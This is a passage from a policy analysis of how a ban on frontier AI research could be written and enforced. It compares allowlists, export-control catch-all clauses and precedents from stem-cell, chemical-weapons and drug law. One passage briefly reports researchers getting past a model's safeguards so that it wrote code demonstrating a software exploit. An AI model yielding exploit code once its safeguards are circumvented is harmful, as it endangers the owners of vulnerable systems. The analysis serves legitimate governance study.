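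A new method would be grounds for suspicion, but it wouldn't prove that the research behind it was unlawful. The optimizer from project C would be new to the inspectors even if the hospital had found it lawfully, and a company might have invented a method before the ban without publishing it. The inspectors could refuse the run while they found out where the method came from.

The technical body would also have to decide how precisely to describe each technique. An entry for "gradient-based optimizers" would permit almost any new optimizer, while an entry that fixed every setting would make ordinary engineering illegal. Data is especially hard to describe at the right level of detail, because Scher and colleagues count data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and developers rarely use exactly the same mixture of data twice. If Ho is right that most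 "algorithmic progress" is really better data, loose entries on data would weaken the restrictions the most.

The list would make many discoveries less useful, but it wouldn't prevent people from making them. With a method a hundred times as efficient as the listed ones, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run using 10²² FLOP, which would fall below the threshold for inspection. Scher concedes that the review can't stop somebody who both discovers a method and trains with it on hidden chips. The list also wouldn't cover ways of getting more out of a finished model without further training, such as better prompting.

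### Approved models

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement enters into force, so he considers preventing monitored chips from running models capable of restricted research. A government could prohibit particular models, permit all models below a certain size, or permit only named models. Scher thinks permitting only named models fits the problem best, because a model's capabilities are hard to verify. With a list of prohibited models, somebody has to show that a model is dangerous, and testers may miss a dangerous skill because they don't know how to bring it out.

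An allowlist of models is hard to fill because somebody has to show that each model can't do restricted research, and Scher says that nobody can currently put an upper limit on what a model can do. Developers could filter research material out of the training data, train the model to refuse such work, or test it and find that it lacks the ability. Scher warns that all of these methods have robustness problems, though they may still help. Regulators would probably have to start with old or weak models that many people have already studied.

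Chips would then have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent Scher can find is digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and it has a poor record. The rule would also apply only to monitored chips. Scher ranks the mechanisms in each group roughly by priority and puts this one last in its group.

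### Relabeling into a permitted category

A researcher who relabels a project to get around a negative list can choose almost any description that isn't on it, and the regulator has to show that the work really belongs to a banned category. Under an allowlist, the researcher has to describe the work as one of the permitted areas.

A specific claim is often easier to check because it implies other facts. A team that says it is doing medical imaging should have scans, permission to use them, radiologists to review the results, and a measure of success such as the share of tumors found. If most of its computing time goes to training on ordinary text, an inspector can see that something is wrong without knowing about training efficiency. The law can also require the team to prove that its project fits the listed area.

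These checks don't help when the permitted description is true. The hospital in project C does have scans and radiologists. A company could build a medical assistant by training a general-purpose model on much of the internet and adding some medical textbooks. Real doctors would use it and patients might benefit, but the company would still have trained a general-purpose model.

Loosely worded entries cause a similar problem. The example allowlist given earlier permits "the safety testing of models already in service". To test whether a model can handle long programming jobs safely, a team has to write many such jobs, along with software to score the answers. Another team could use the same jobs and software to train a stronger model. Anyone hoping to relabel a project would look for an entry like this, so regulators should worry most about the loosest entry.

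If a team avoids the allowlist by calling its work statistics, it doesn't have to show that the work fits a permitted category. The regulator therefore has to prove what the work actually is, as it would under a negative list.

### The five projects under an allowlist

This table applies the approved-methods list from the November 2025 agreement and the specimen allowlist of topics, which permits medical imaging, weather forecasting and safety testing. The last column leaves out the agreement's separate restrictions on research.

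| Project | Allowlist of topics | Allowlist of training methods |
|---|---|---|
| A: cheaper training presented as energy saving | Illegal | Developers can't use the method in monitored runs |
| B: general problem solver without neural networks | Illegal if it counts as AI | Probably not covered |
| C: optimizer from a hospital | Legal, and the optimizer can spread | Scan reader legal, but no optimizer in monitored runs |
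| D: interpretability study | Probably illegal | Study legal, some uses blocked |
| E: students re-running a 2024 method | Illegal | Legal |

The topic list stops project A as described, since energy saving isn't on it. The team could get around this by trying its method on a weather model first and calling the project forecasting. The list also stops projects D and E, which makes the ban too broad. Project D is an interpretability study of a failed training run, which doesn't count as a safety test of a model in service. The students in project E are working on language models, which no entry permits.

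The methods list does better on most of the projects. For project C it comes close to what a well-aimed ban should achieve, because the hospital can build its scan reader while the optimizer stays out of large general models. The students' method would probably be on the list, and their run would almost certainly be too small to need approval anyway. In project D, inspectors would refuse the run if the explanation led to a new technique, but they might well approve it if the explanation only helped engineers choose better settings for an old one. The list probably wouldn't restrict project B at all, because Scher and colleagues define a training run as one that adjusts an AI's parameters, and a program made of logical rules and search may not have any.

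### The 2001 list of stem-cell lines

The United States once used an allowlist to decide which research on human embryonic stem cells the federal government would pay for. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow from an embryo and keep alive. Scientists had to have begun deriving the line before 9 p.m. that day. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, set out the conditions and created a registry of eligible lines in its *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research on Existing Human Embryonic* (2001).

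The policy limited funding but did not ban any research. Scientists could still use private, state or local money to work on any line their state's law allowed. The policy also made federal grants available for this research for the first time.

Bush said more than 60 lines existed, and Progress Educational Trust's *NIH lists stem cells available for research* reported that NIH had identified 64. When the registry opened that November, it had 72 lines at 11 institutions. But BioCentury's *NIH posts stem cell registry* (2001) noted that the total included cells that nobody had yet turned into viable lines. Agres reported in *News Notes* that only one of the five lines from Wisconsin was ready to distribute.

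By January 2009, the month Bush left office, NIH's table listed 78 derivations but only 21 available lines. All nine derivations at the company CyThera and all six at the Karolinska Institute had failed to grow into usable cultures. A donor had withdrawn one Swedish line, and for another 38 derivations, at six institutions, the table gave no number of available lines. Most of the pre-2001 lines, including available ones, were contaminated by the mouse cells that laboratories had grown them on, which left few of them with any value for treating patients.

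The early totals of embryonic stem cell lines were too high partly because the conditions for listing a line concerned where the cells came from. NIH asked for a signed assurance about dates, consent and the origin of the embryo, none of which showed that the cells would grow. A long allowlist of AI topics could mislead in the same way, because researchers may lack the data or methods to study them.

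Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy affected American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists also discovered in 1998 and that the policy didn't affect. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy would be a likely cause.

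They found that American follow-on research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Over the whole period, output fell by about 33% at the 25 top-ranked American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely, and the others less fully. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001.

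Private money probably explains much of the difference. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The institute kept its embryonic research physically separate from federally funded work. State funding came too late to start the recovery, because no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty before it. Bush announced his decision in August 2001, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the announcement can hardly explain most of that year's drop. If scientists stopped citing the core papers to avoid attention from funders, that form of relabeling would also look like less research in the citation data.

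A second comparison, with research on adult and animal stem cells, found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. The authors distrust this comparison because scientists could move between the fields. But if Americans had simply moved into adult and animal research, the gap should have looked larger. The smaller gap suggests that American work on all kinds of stem cells fell behind, either because the policy also hurt research on adult and animal cells or for some unrelated reason.

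The initial decline is more informative about an AI research ban than the recovery is, because American scientists recovered by using private money and working with foreign partners, both of which were legal. A national ban on unlisted research would stop privately funded projects too, and a treaty would stop most foreign ones. Relabeling also did little to help scientists get federal money for a new cell line. A line is a physical thing with a recorded origin, so they would have had to lie to pass off a new one as an old one.

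### Adding entries to the list

The main objection to an allowlist is that it limits research to what existed when the list was drafted. Bush intended the stem-cell policy to do this because he didn't want federal money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. *Thompson Forced to Defend President's Stem-Cell Decision*, in Psychiatric News, reports that health secretary Tommy Thompson told senators the president did not intend to reconsider the cutoff date. By 2009 scientists had created more than 700 stem-cell lines with private money.

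Supporters of allowlists can reply that governments can add entries, as the United States eventually did. President Barack Obama lifted the cutoff in March 2009, and NIH published new guidelines in July. Progress Educational Trust's *Human embryonic stem cell lines may now be submitted for US federal* explains that laboratories could then submit lines for approval, and that a working group advised the NIH director on which to accept. The guidelines required the donor's informed consent and excluded embryos created for research, with more lenient rules for older lines. NIH approved the first new lines in December, nine months after Obama's order and more than eight years after the cutoff.

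Adding an entry therefore required a rule for eligibility, evidence from the applicant and a reviewer. For stem cells, reviewers could find most of the evidence in consent forms and laboratory records. A training method has no equivalent paperwork, because reviewers would need to know how much it would improve a large model. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a developer couldn't show this with a run above 10²² FLOP, since the method would be illegal at that scale until it was listed. The technical body would have to make an exception, run the test itself or rely on small experiments, which are a poor guide to large ones.

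Political approval of new methods could also be slow. In an emergency, the agreement would let the head of the technical body change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days without waiting for approval, but this power doesn't cover the list of methods. The United States and China could each veto an addition to the list, and either might do so because a rival's company had invented the method.

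Even with good evidence and no veto, the reviewers would need to decide what counts as safe. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, published a method for training a system on people's preferences between its behaviors. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, which also made it far more useful. Reviewers considering the method in 2017 would have had to predict both effects. An allowlist of known methods spares inspectors that kind of prediction only until somebody applies to add a new method.

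## Catch-all clauses modeled on export-control end-use rules

Drafters who doubt that a list can be complete might add a general clause to cover what it misses. US export controls have worked this way for decades. An exporter first checks a list of sensitive goods, but even an unlisted product needs a license if the exporter knows, for example, that it is going to a chemical weapons program. A similar clause for AI could in principle cover research that the drafters didn't think to list, as well as listed research done under a different name.

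### How the US rules add a catch-all to a list

Suppose an American company wants to sell a pump to a foreign buyer. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, require roughly three steps:

1. The company looks for the pump on the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology mostly by their technical features. If the list controls the pump for the buyer's country, the company needs a license.
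2. If not, the company turns to Part 744 of the regulations, which restricts certain end uses, such as making chemical weapons, and certain end users, such as some foreign military intelligence agencies.
3. The company still needs a license if it knows that the pump is going to one of these uses or users, or if BIS has informed it that this sale requires one.

*EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, calls this a catch-all control. The chemical weapons clause applies to every item under the regulations and every destination, so it would cover even an ordinary pump.

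These clauses can cover any item, but only for listed end uses, so they are less general than their name suggests. For example, the nuclear clause covers nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside international safeguards, and a few activities such as isotope separation. It exempts 22 countries and generally excludes mining and fusion reactors. An AI clause would also have to name an end use, but "making general-purpose AI more capable" is much harder to recognize than building a bomb, because it is a matter of degree and many ordinary projects contribute a little to it.

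A catch-all control also requires a license rather than banning the export, although BIS applies a presumption of denial in some cases, including exports for foreign military intelligence.

BIS can use an "is informed" notice to require a license for a particular activity, regardless of what the exporter already knew. It can send the notice to one company by letter or publish it for everyone. If goods are already on their way when the notice arrives, BIS rules require the exporter to stop until it has a license. According to the legal website Just Security, the government does not publish the individual letters, which often come before broader public restrictions.

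### What counts as knowledge

An exporter can "know" about a prohibited use without being certain of it. BIS defines knowledge of a fact, such as a buyer's plan to make weapons, to include "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more.

Under BIS guidance, an exporter can generally rely on what a buyer tells it unless it notices a "red flag", a suspicious circumstance that it then has to check. One of the agency's examples is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.

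The standard has become more important in practice. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, describes a $140 million settlement in July 2025 between the US government and a company that sold chip-design software to China. BIS based its part of the case on what the company actually knew and on what it had "reason to know", including facts it was aware had a "high probability" of being true. The regulations had included the "high probability" wording since 1996.

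Cadence Design Systems sold to a Chinese military university on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements. The university bought under a different name, but this didn't make the sales legal, because some of Cadence's employees in China knew who the customer was. The government was slow to act, reaching a settlement ten years after the sales began in 2015.

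### Restrictions on people as well as goods

Most of Part 744 is about items, but § 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, restricts what people do. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Without a license, they may not "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs in the places the rule covers, or the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

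Support includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these uses. A chemist who takes a job in a foreign weapons laboratory could break the rule without exporting anything. This is probably the most useful part of the export rules for a research ban because it already covers people's work.

BIS can also inform people that a particular activity needs a license because it could involve this kind of support. In October 2022 it did so for certain work on advanced chip factories in China, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. The first version covered people whose employers were already subject to allied governments' own controls, and BIS later exempted most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or close allies. A person who hasn't received a notice still needs a license if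 they know about a prohibited use.

### The European version

Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 requires authorization to export unlisted goods, software and technology if a national authority has informed the exporter that the items are or may be for use in weapons of mass destruction. The same rule applies to items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and to parts for military goods that were exported without authorization.

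The main difference arises when the authority has not informed a European exporter of such a use but the exporter is aware of it. The exporter must notify the authority, which then decides whether the export needs authorization. An American exporter in the same position automatically needs a license. The European standard is also narrower, since lawyers usually read "aware" as actual knowledge. Member states may, however, extend the rule to exporters with grounds for suspicion.

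A duty to notify would suit some research better than a ban. In project C, a hospital team finds an optimizer that also speeds up the training of general models. Under a duty to notify, the team could report the discovery and wait for a decision, without having broken the law by accident. But the team would have to recognize what it had found, and the authority would need enough experts to answer quickly.

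### Uses for AI since 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, which the company had designed to fit under the October 2023 limits. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended that month, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 products. The government began granting licenses in August.

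The notice also covered other chips with the H20's memory speed or connection speed, so Nvidia couldn't avoid it by renaming the chip. It took effect immediately, whereas the public rule on the A800 and H800 took thirteen months. But officials first had to decide to send the notice, and by the time they did, Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year.

BIS extended the catch-all to AI training the following month. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated May 13, says that three activities may need a license if a person knows that someone will use the resulting model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

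- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train models for parties based in China or other arms-embargoed countries
- transferring chips that such a provider already holds, for the same kind of training
- providing support or employment, as a US person, that may assist such training

The last of these could cover an American engineer who helps a Chinese company train a model, even if she never handles a chip. The statement also forbids exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning about a use to escape the rules. The law firm Miller & Chevalier points out that the statement's warning to cloud providers about these uses may help BIS argue that a provider had knowledge. A regulator of AI research could also publish warnings about harmless-looking methods, which would make ignorance harder to claim.

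The Entity List names foreign organizations, but a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the license requirements to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, so BIS no longer had to find and name each subsidiary. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner had to find out the owner's share or get a license.

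BIS suspended the affiliates rule on November 10, 2025, after a trade truce with China. The suspension is set to last through November 9, 2026, after which the rule returns unless BIS extends the pause. BIS had also stopped adding names to the Entity List. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the last addition was in October 2025 and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies had found this pause to be the longest since 2008. A research ban that names laboratories would need something like the affiliates rule, since a named laboratory could otherwise avoid the ban by founding a subsidiary. Such a ban could also be suspended as part of a trade deal.

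### The restriction on Fable 5

The broadest "is informed" notice for AI so far restricted access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter restricted access by any foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

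Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited. The first is § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The second is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

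Neither power fits the letter well. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets out a version of § 744.22 that covers the intelligence services of ten countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also restricted Canadians and Japanese. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

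It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside the rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power.

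The government has some replies. Mayer Brown thinks the finding of a military-intelligence risk has some factual basis in the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. The Harvard essay suggests that Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone with access to a model trains another model on its answers. But the essay compares this to reverse engineering a finished program, and the export rules don't count giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote it before the letter became public.

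The facts were also disputed. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the notice restricted one company's product and left the same ability available elsewhere.

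In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two members of Congress from each party asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard and what would persuade it to withdraw the restriction. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that license applications do, S&P Global reported.

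A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the government had relaxed them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organizations. The Center for Data Innovation complained that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered or ended the restriction.

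The government used a general clause to remove a product from worldwide use within hours, although no list named the product and officials had apparently never treated access to a model as an export before. For people who worry about a sudden discovery in AI, this is a strong argument for catch-all clauses. It is also a good reason to worry about them, because people bound by a clause that officials can stretch this far have little idea what it covers.

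### What changes when the subject is research

In an export, a seller transfers an item to a buyer at a specific time. Research often involves no seller, buyer or transfer, and the item may not exist yet.

In many projects the researcher is also the end user. The company in project B, which is building a general problem solver without neural networks, would use the solver itself. There is no separate customer to sign an end-use statement or to place a suspicious order, like the bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter looks for red flags in a customer's behavior, but a researcher would have to look for them in her own. A regulator could look for other warning signs, such as a medical team that buys far more chips than its scans require.

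AI research may also involve no shipment or border crossing. The government did cut off Fable 5, so R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But Fable 5 ran on servers that one company controlled. A training method can fit in a short file, and a team can finish developing it before anyone outside the laboratory hears about the project.

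Publication makes the knowledge standard hard to apply. An exporter has one or a few buyers and can ask what they plan to do. A researcher who publishes a better training method can be almost sure that somebody will use it to build stronger models, but can't say who. If that counts as knowledge, the clause covers nearly all useful publications about training. If the clause applies only when the researcher knows of a particular user, she can avoid it by publishing the method instead of sending it to one company.

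US export rules mostly avoid the problem by excluding published research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (§ 734.8) places such technology and software outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to a BIS FAQ, even a collaboration with an organization on the Entity List needs no license if it stays within fundamental research.

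The exclusion doesn't apply to controlled technology that researchers receive from others, or to results they decide to keep secret. The part of § 744.6 on advanced chips mentions the exclusion, but the part on weapons programs doesn't, so a scientist who knowingly works for a foreign weapons program probably can't rely on it.

If an AI research ban copied § 734.8, it would treat secret work more strictly than open work. That distinction makes sense for exports, because foreign buyers can already get published information and controlling it would achieve little. But a research ban is meant to stop the information from existing or spreading. A university team working on project A, which cuts the compute for training a language model by a third, could make its work lawful by promising to publish it. A company that found the same method and kept it secret would break the law, even though it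 had done less to spread the method.

Drafters could leave out the exclusion for published research, but then they would have to defend a ban on publishing science, which the US export rules avoid. A compromise would exempt published research that only explains something and cover published methods that people can use directly, though machine learning papers often contain both.

### Three specimen clauses

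Each of these clauses would apply whether or not a list names the research. The purpose clause borrows from § 744.22, which covers items intended "entirely or in part" for a prohibited use, so that a researcher can't escape by pointing to a second, harmless aim:

> No person shall conduct research with the purpose, entirely or in part, of making general-purpose AI more capable or reducing the computation needed to train it.

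The knowledge clause follows the export rules most closely:

> No person shall conduct research, or share its results, knowing that someone will use the results to make general-purpose AI more capable or to reduce the computation needed to train it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use.

The effect clause leaves out the researcher's state of mind altogether:

> No person shall conduct research that is likely to make general-purpose AI more capable or to reduce the computation needed to train it, whatever the person intends or knows.

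| Project | Purpose clause | Knowledge clause | Effect clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheaper training presented as energy saving | Probably illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| B: general problem solver without neural networks | Illegal | Legal until it shows promise | Legal until it shows promise |
| C: optimizer from a hospital | Legal | Scan reader legal, sharing the optimizer probably not | Depends on when a court judges the effect |
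| D: interpretability study | Study legal, most later uses illegal | Publishing it may be illegal | Possibly illegal |
| E: students re-running a 2024 method | Legal | Legal | Legal |

Project A's team could say that its purpose is to save energy. But the project saves energy by reducing computation, and a court might well decide that people also intend the means they choose. The other two clauses don't have this difficulty, because the team knows that developers will use the method to train models with less computation, which is its only use. None of the clauses would cover better cooling or cheaper power, since neither reduces computation.

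Project B is the best argument for the purpose clause. The company wants to build general AI and has probably told its investors so, which makes the work illegal under that clause from the first day. The other clauses cover only work that is likely to have the banned effect. An honest expert would say this project is unlikely to, because most attempts to build general AI without neural networks will probably fail. The same reasoning would exempt any project that is unlikely to work, including one that eventually succeeds. Drafters could replace "is likely to" with "could", but the clauses would then cover almost all computer science research, because almost any of it could make AI more capable.

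The hospital in project C doesn't violate the purpose clause, because it only wants to read scans. A company that then adapted the optimizer for language models would break the law, though one that only used it in a training run could argue that it wasn't doing research. The knowledge clause doesn't apply to the hospital until somebody there realizes what the optimizer can do. An email from a language-model company asking for the code would be a red flag. After that, the team could keep using its scan reader but would have to consider carefully whether to publish the method behind it.

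Whether the effect clause covers project C depends on when the effect is judged. Before the work began, nobody would have called a better optimizer for general models a likely result, but afterwards anyone could see that it was one. If a court considers only what was likely beforehand, the clause covers neither the hospital's work nor the next accidental discovery. If it judges by results, the hospital has committed an offense that it couldn't have foreseen. Export law has less of this problem because the item already exists when the exporter has to decide.

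The only purpose of the interpretability study in project D is to explain why a training run fails. The purpose clause allows this and restricts most of the later work that uses the explanation to build stronger models, which is close to what a well-aimed ban should achieve. The knowledge clause is harsher because interpretability researchers know that developers read their papers, so a prosecutor could argue that they were aware of a high probability of misuse. Researchers who study training failures for safety would then have a reason to stop publishing or avoid the subject.

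None of the three clauses covers the students in project E, because they aren't trying to advance the field, and repeating a published method on one graphics card adds nothing that others could use. The negative list in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft might have covered them, and the specimen allowlist of topics did.

### Whether such a clause defeats relabeling

The argument that it does has three steps:

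1. Relabeling changes how people describe research but leaves what it achieves the same.
2. Whether research falls under a list depends on its description.
3. Whether it falls under a catch-all clause depends on its purpose or effect, which a new description doesn't change.

For the effect clause, this is almost true by definition, as it was for the effects test in the *If Anyone Builds It* list. But someone has to predict the effect before the experiment, and the main evidence may be the researchers' own proposal. A proposal for project A that mentions only electricity could mislead an official who doesn't know the field. Relabeling would still work sometimes, though an expert reviewer should catch the obvious cases.

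The argument is weaker when applied to purpose. People usually have several reasons for what they do, and describing a project differently can give them another. A scientist who joins project A because she cares about the climate has a different purpose from a colleague who wants a stronger model, even if they write the code together. The words "entirely or in part" help with a team with mixed motives, but not if everyone on the team sincerely wants to save energy and a court reads "purpose" to mean the final goal.

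A company could also evade a knowledge clause by keeping its staff from knowing what their work is for. It could, for example, split a project among five teams so that only a manager abroad understands what the parts add up to. BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid relevant information, and a research ban could do the same. But researchers normally don't know where their work will lead, so deliberate ignorance would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary ignorance in research than in exports.

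The main objection to purpose and knowledge clauses is that they make guilt depend on the researcher's state of mind. Two people could run the same experiment and get the same result, but only one would have committed a crime. The evidence would be emails, notebooks and grant applications, so people would soon learn to write less down. The law would then be hardest on researchers who are frank about their aims, and they are probably not the ones a regulator should worry about most.

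Supporters can answer that courts often judge intent, in fraud and attempted murder for example, and usually infer it from what people did. If project A's team tested its method on thirty language models and measured the electricity once, a jury could infer that the team was mainly interested in language models. This answer works well for project A but less well for the interpretability study, because a team that wants to prevent training failures and a team that wants to exploit the explanation would run many of the same tests.

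The effect clause removes the need to prove state of mind, but it makes the hospital liable for something it neither intended nor knew about. Adding a knowledge standard would protect the hospital but bring back the problem of proof. A licensing rule would ease this trade-off because a researcher could ask for permission without admitting to a crime, though she would still need to realize that she had to ask.

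### Notices to individual researchers

An "is informed" notice would partly solve the problem of proof. If a regulator had told the project A team in writing that its work needed a license, the team could hardly claim later that it hadn't known. The notice would also give honest researchers a clear answer, at least about the project it named.

The regulator would first have to learn that the project existed. BIS can find out about exports from customs filings, license applications and sellers' public announcements. Small research projects produce much less paperwork, and the ones that need only a few chips are the hardest to find. Unless laboratories had to register unlisted work in advance, as Allied Law No. 25 required in occupied Germany, most notices would probably go to large companies that the government was already watching.

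A private notice that a method is dangerous would bind only the team that received it. Other teams working on the same idea could continue, and might not know there was a problem. A public notice would bind everyone, but it would also reveal to every laboratory which method the government considers powerful enough to stop. This was less of a problem with the chip notices, because a buyer who learns that the H20 is useful still can't make one, whereas a skilled researcher who learns that a training method works may be able to reconstruct it.

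## How general clauses have worked for chemicals, drugs and pathogens

Regulators of chemicals and drugs have decades of experience with evasion, because a chemist can often alter a molecule slightly and keep its effect. This is the borderline case described earlier, because the substance changes as well as its name. Rules on dangerous pathogens are closer to an AI research ban because they restrict experiments, whose results nobody knows in advance.

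### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose, which provides a physical check on what a state claims. A state can't plausibly claim that it needs fifty tonnes of nerve agent for research. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion.

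The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, but they mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors look for. Chlorine is not on any of them, because water companies and factories use it in enormous amounts. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection agency, concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on at least two towns. Syria denied the attacks, and it could not have defended them on the grounds that chlorine was unlisted.

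Novichok agents are a harder test because their makers kept them secret. Soviet chemists developed these nerve agents from the 1970s onward, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, revealed it in 1992. The schedules still didn't include them in March 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The attack still counted as a use of chemical weapons, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose.

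In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with little use except as weapons. The changes, the first to the schedules since the treaty began, took effect in June 2020. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned that August, the OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The general purpose criterion covered it without any amendment.

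The criterion helped inspectors much less. States must declare any chemical weapons they hold, listed or not, but a state can hide a weapon by not declaring it. Routine inspections of industry depend mostly on the schedules, and inspectors who take samples at a chemical plant are checking for undeclared listed chemicals. In September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

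Relabeling a chemical gives a state no legal advantage, although it may help the state avoid detection. Claiming a permitted purpose has worked better. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theater by pumping in an anesthetic gas related to fentanyl, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, and the treaty's members argued about such uses for years. In 2021 a majority decided that spraying drugs of this kind was inconsistent with law enforcement.

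The wording has also been used against at least one person it wasn't meant for. The US statute that implements the treaty copies its broad definition, and federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under it after she spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, and most of the justices held that Congress hadn't clearly meant to cover such a local crime.

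An AI treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention by using a general clause to determine what is illegal and a list to determine what laboratories must declare. Leaving a method off the list would make it harder to find but wouldn't make it legal. The convention's test of whether types and quantities fit a permitted purpose would transfer in part, since a medical-imaging team would struggle to explain why it needed 10,000 chips. But the test would miss a team that discovers a better training method on eight chips, because the method can spread without a stockpile.

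The other differences are less encouraging. Toxicologists can measure how much of a chemical kills an animal, but there is no agreed scale for how much a method adds to a future model's ability. Few people openly defend poison gas, but the largest AI companies advertise that they are trying to make general-purpose AI more capable. And because the convention treats research as a permitted purpose, applying it has mostly meant identifying weapons programs and has never required sorting a whole science into dangerous and harmless experiments.

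### Altered drugs in the United States

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists illegal drugs by name. By the early 1980s, chemists were selling variants of fentanyl and other opioids that the list didn't include. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Courts generally apply it in three steps:

1. The new substance must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest schedules.
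2. It must also have a substantially similar or greater stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.
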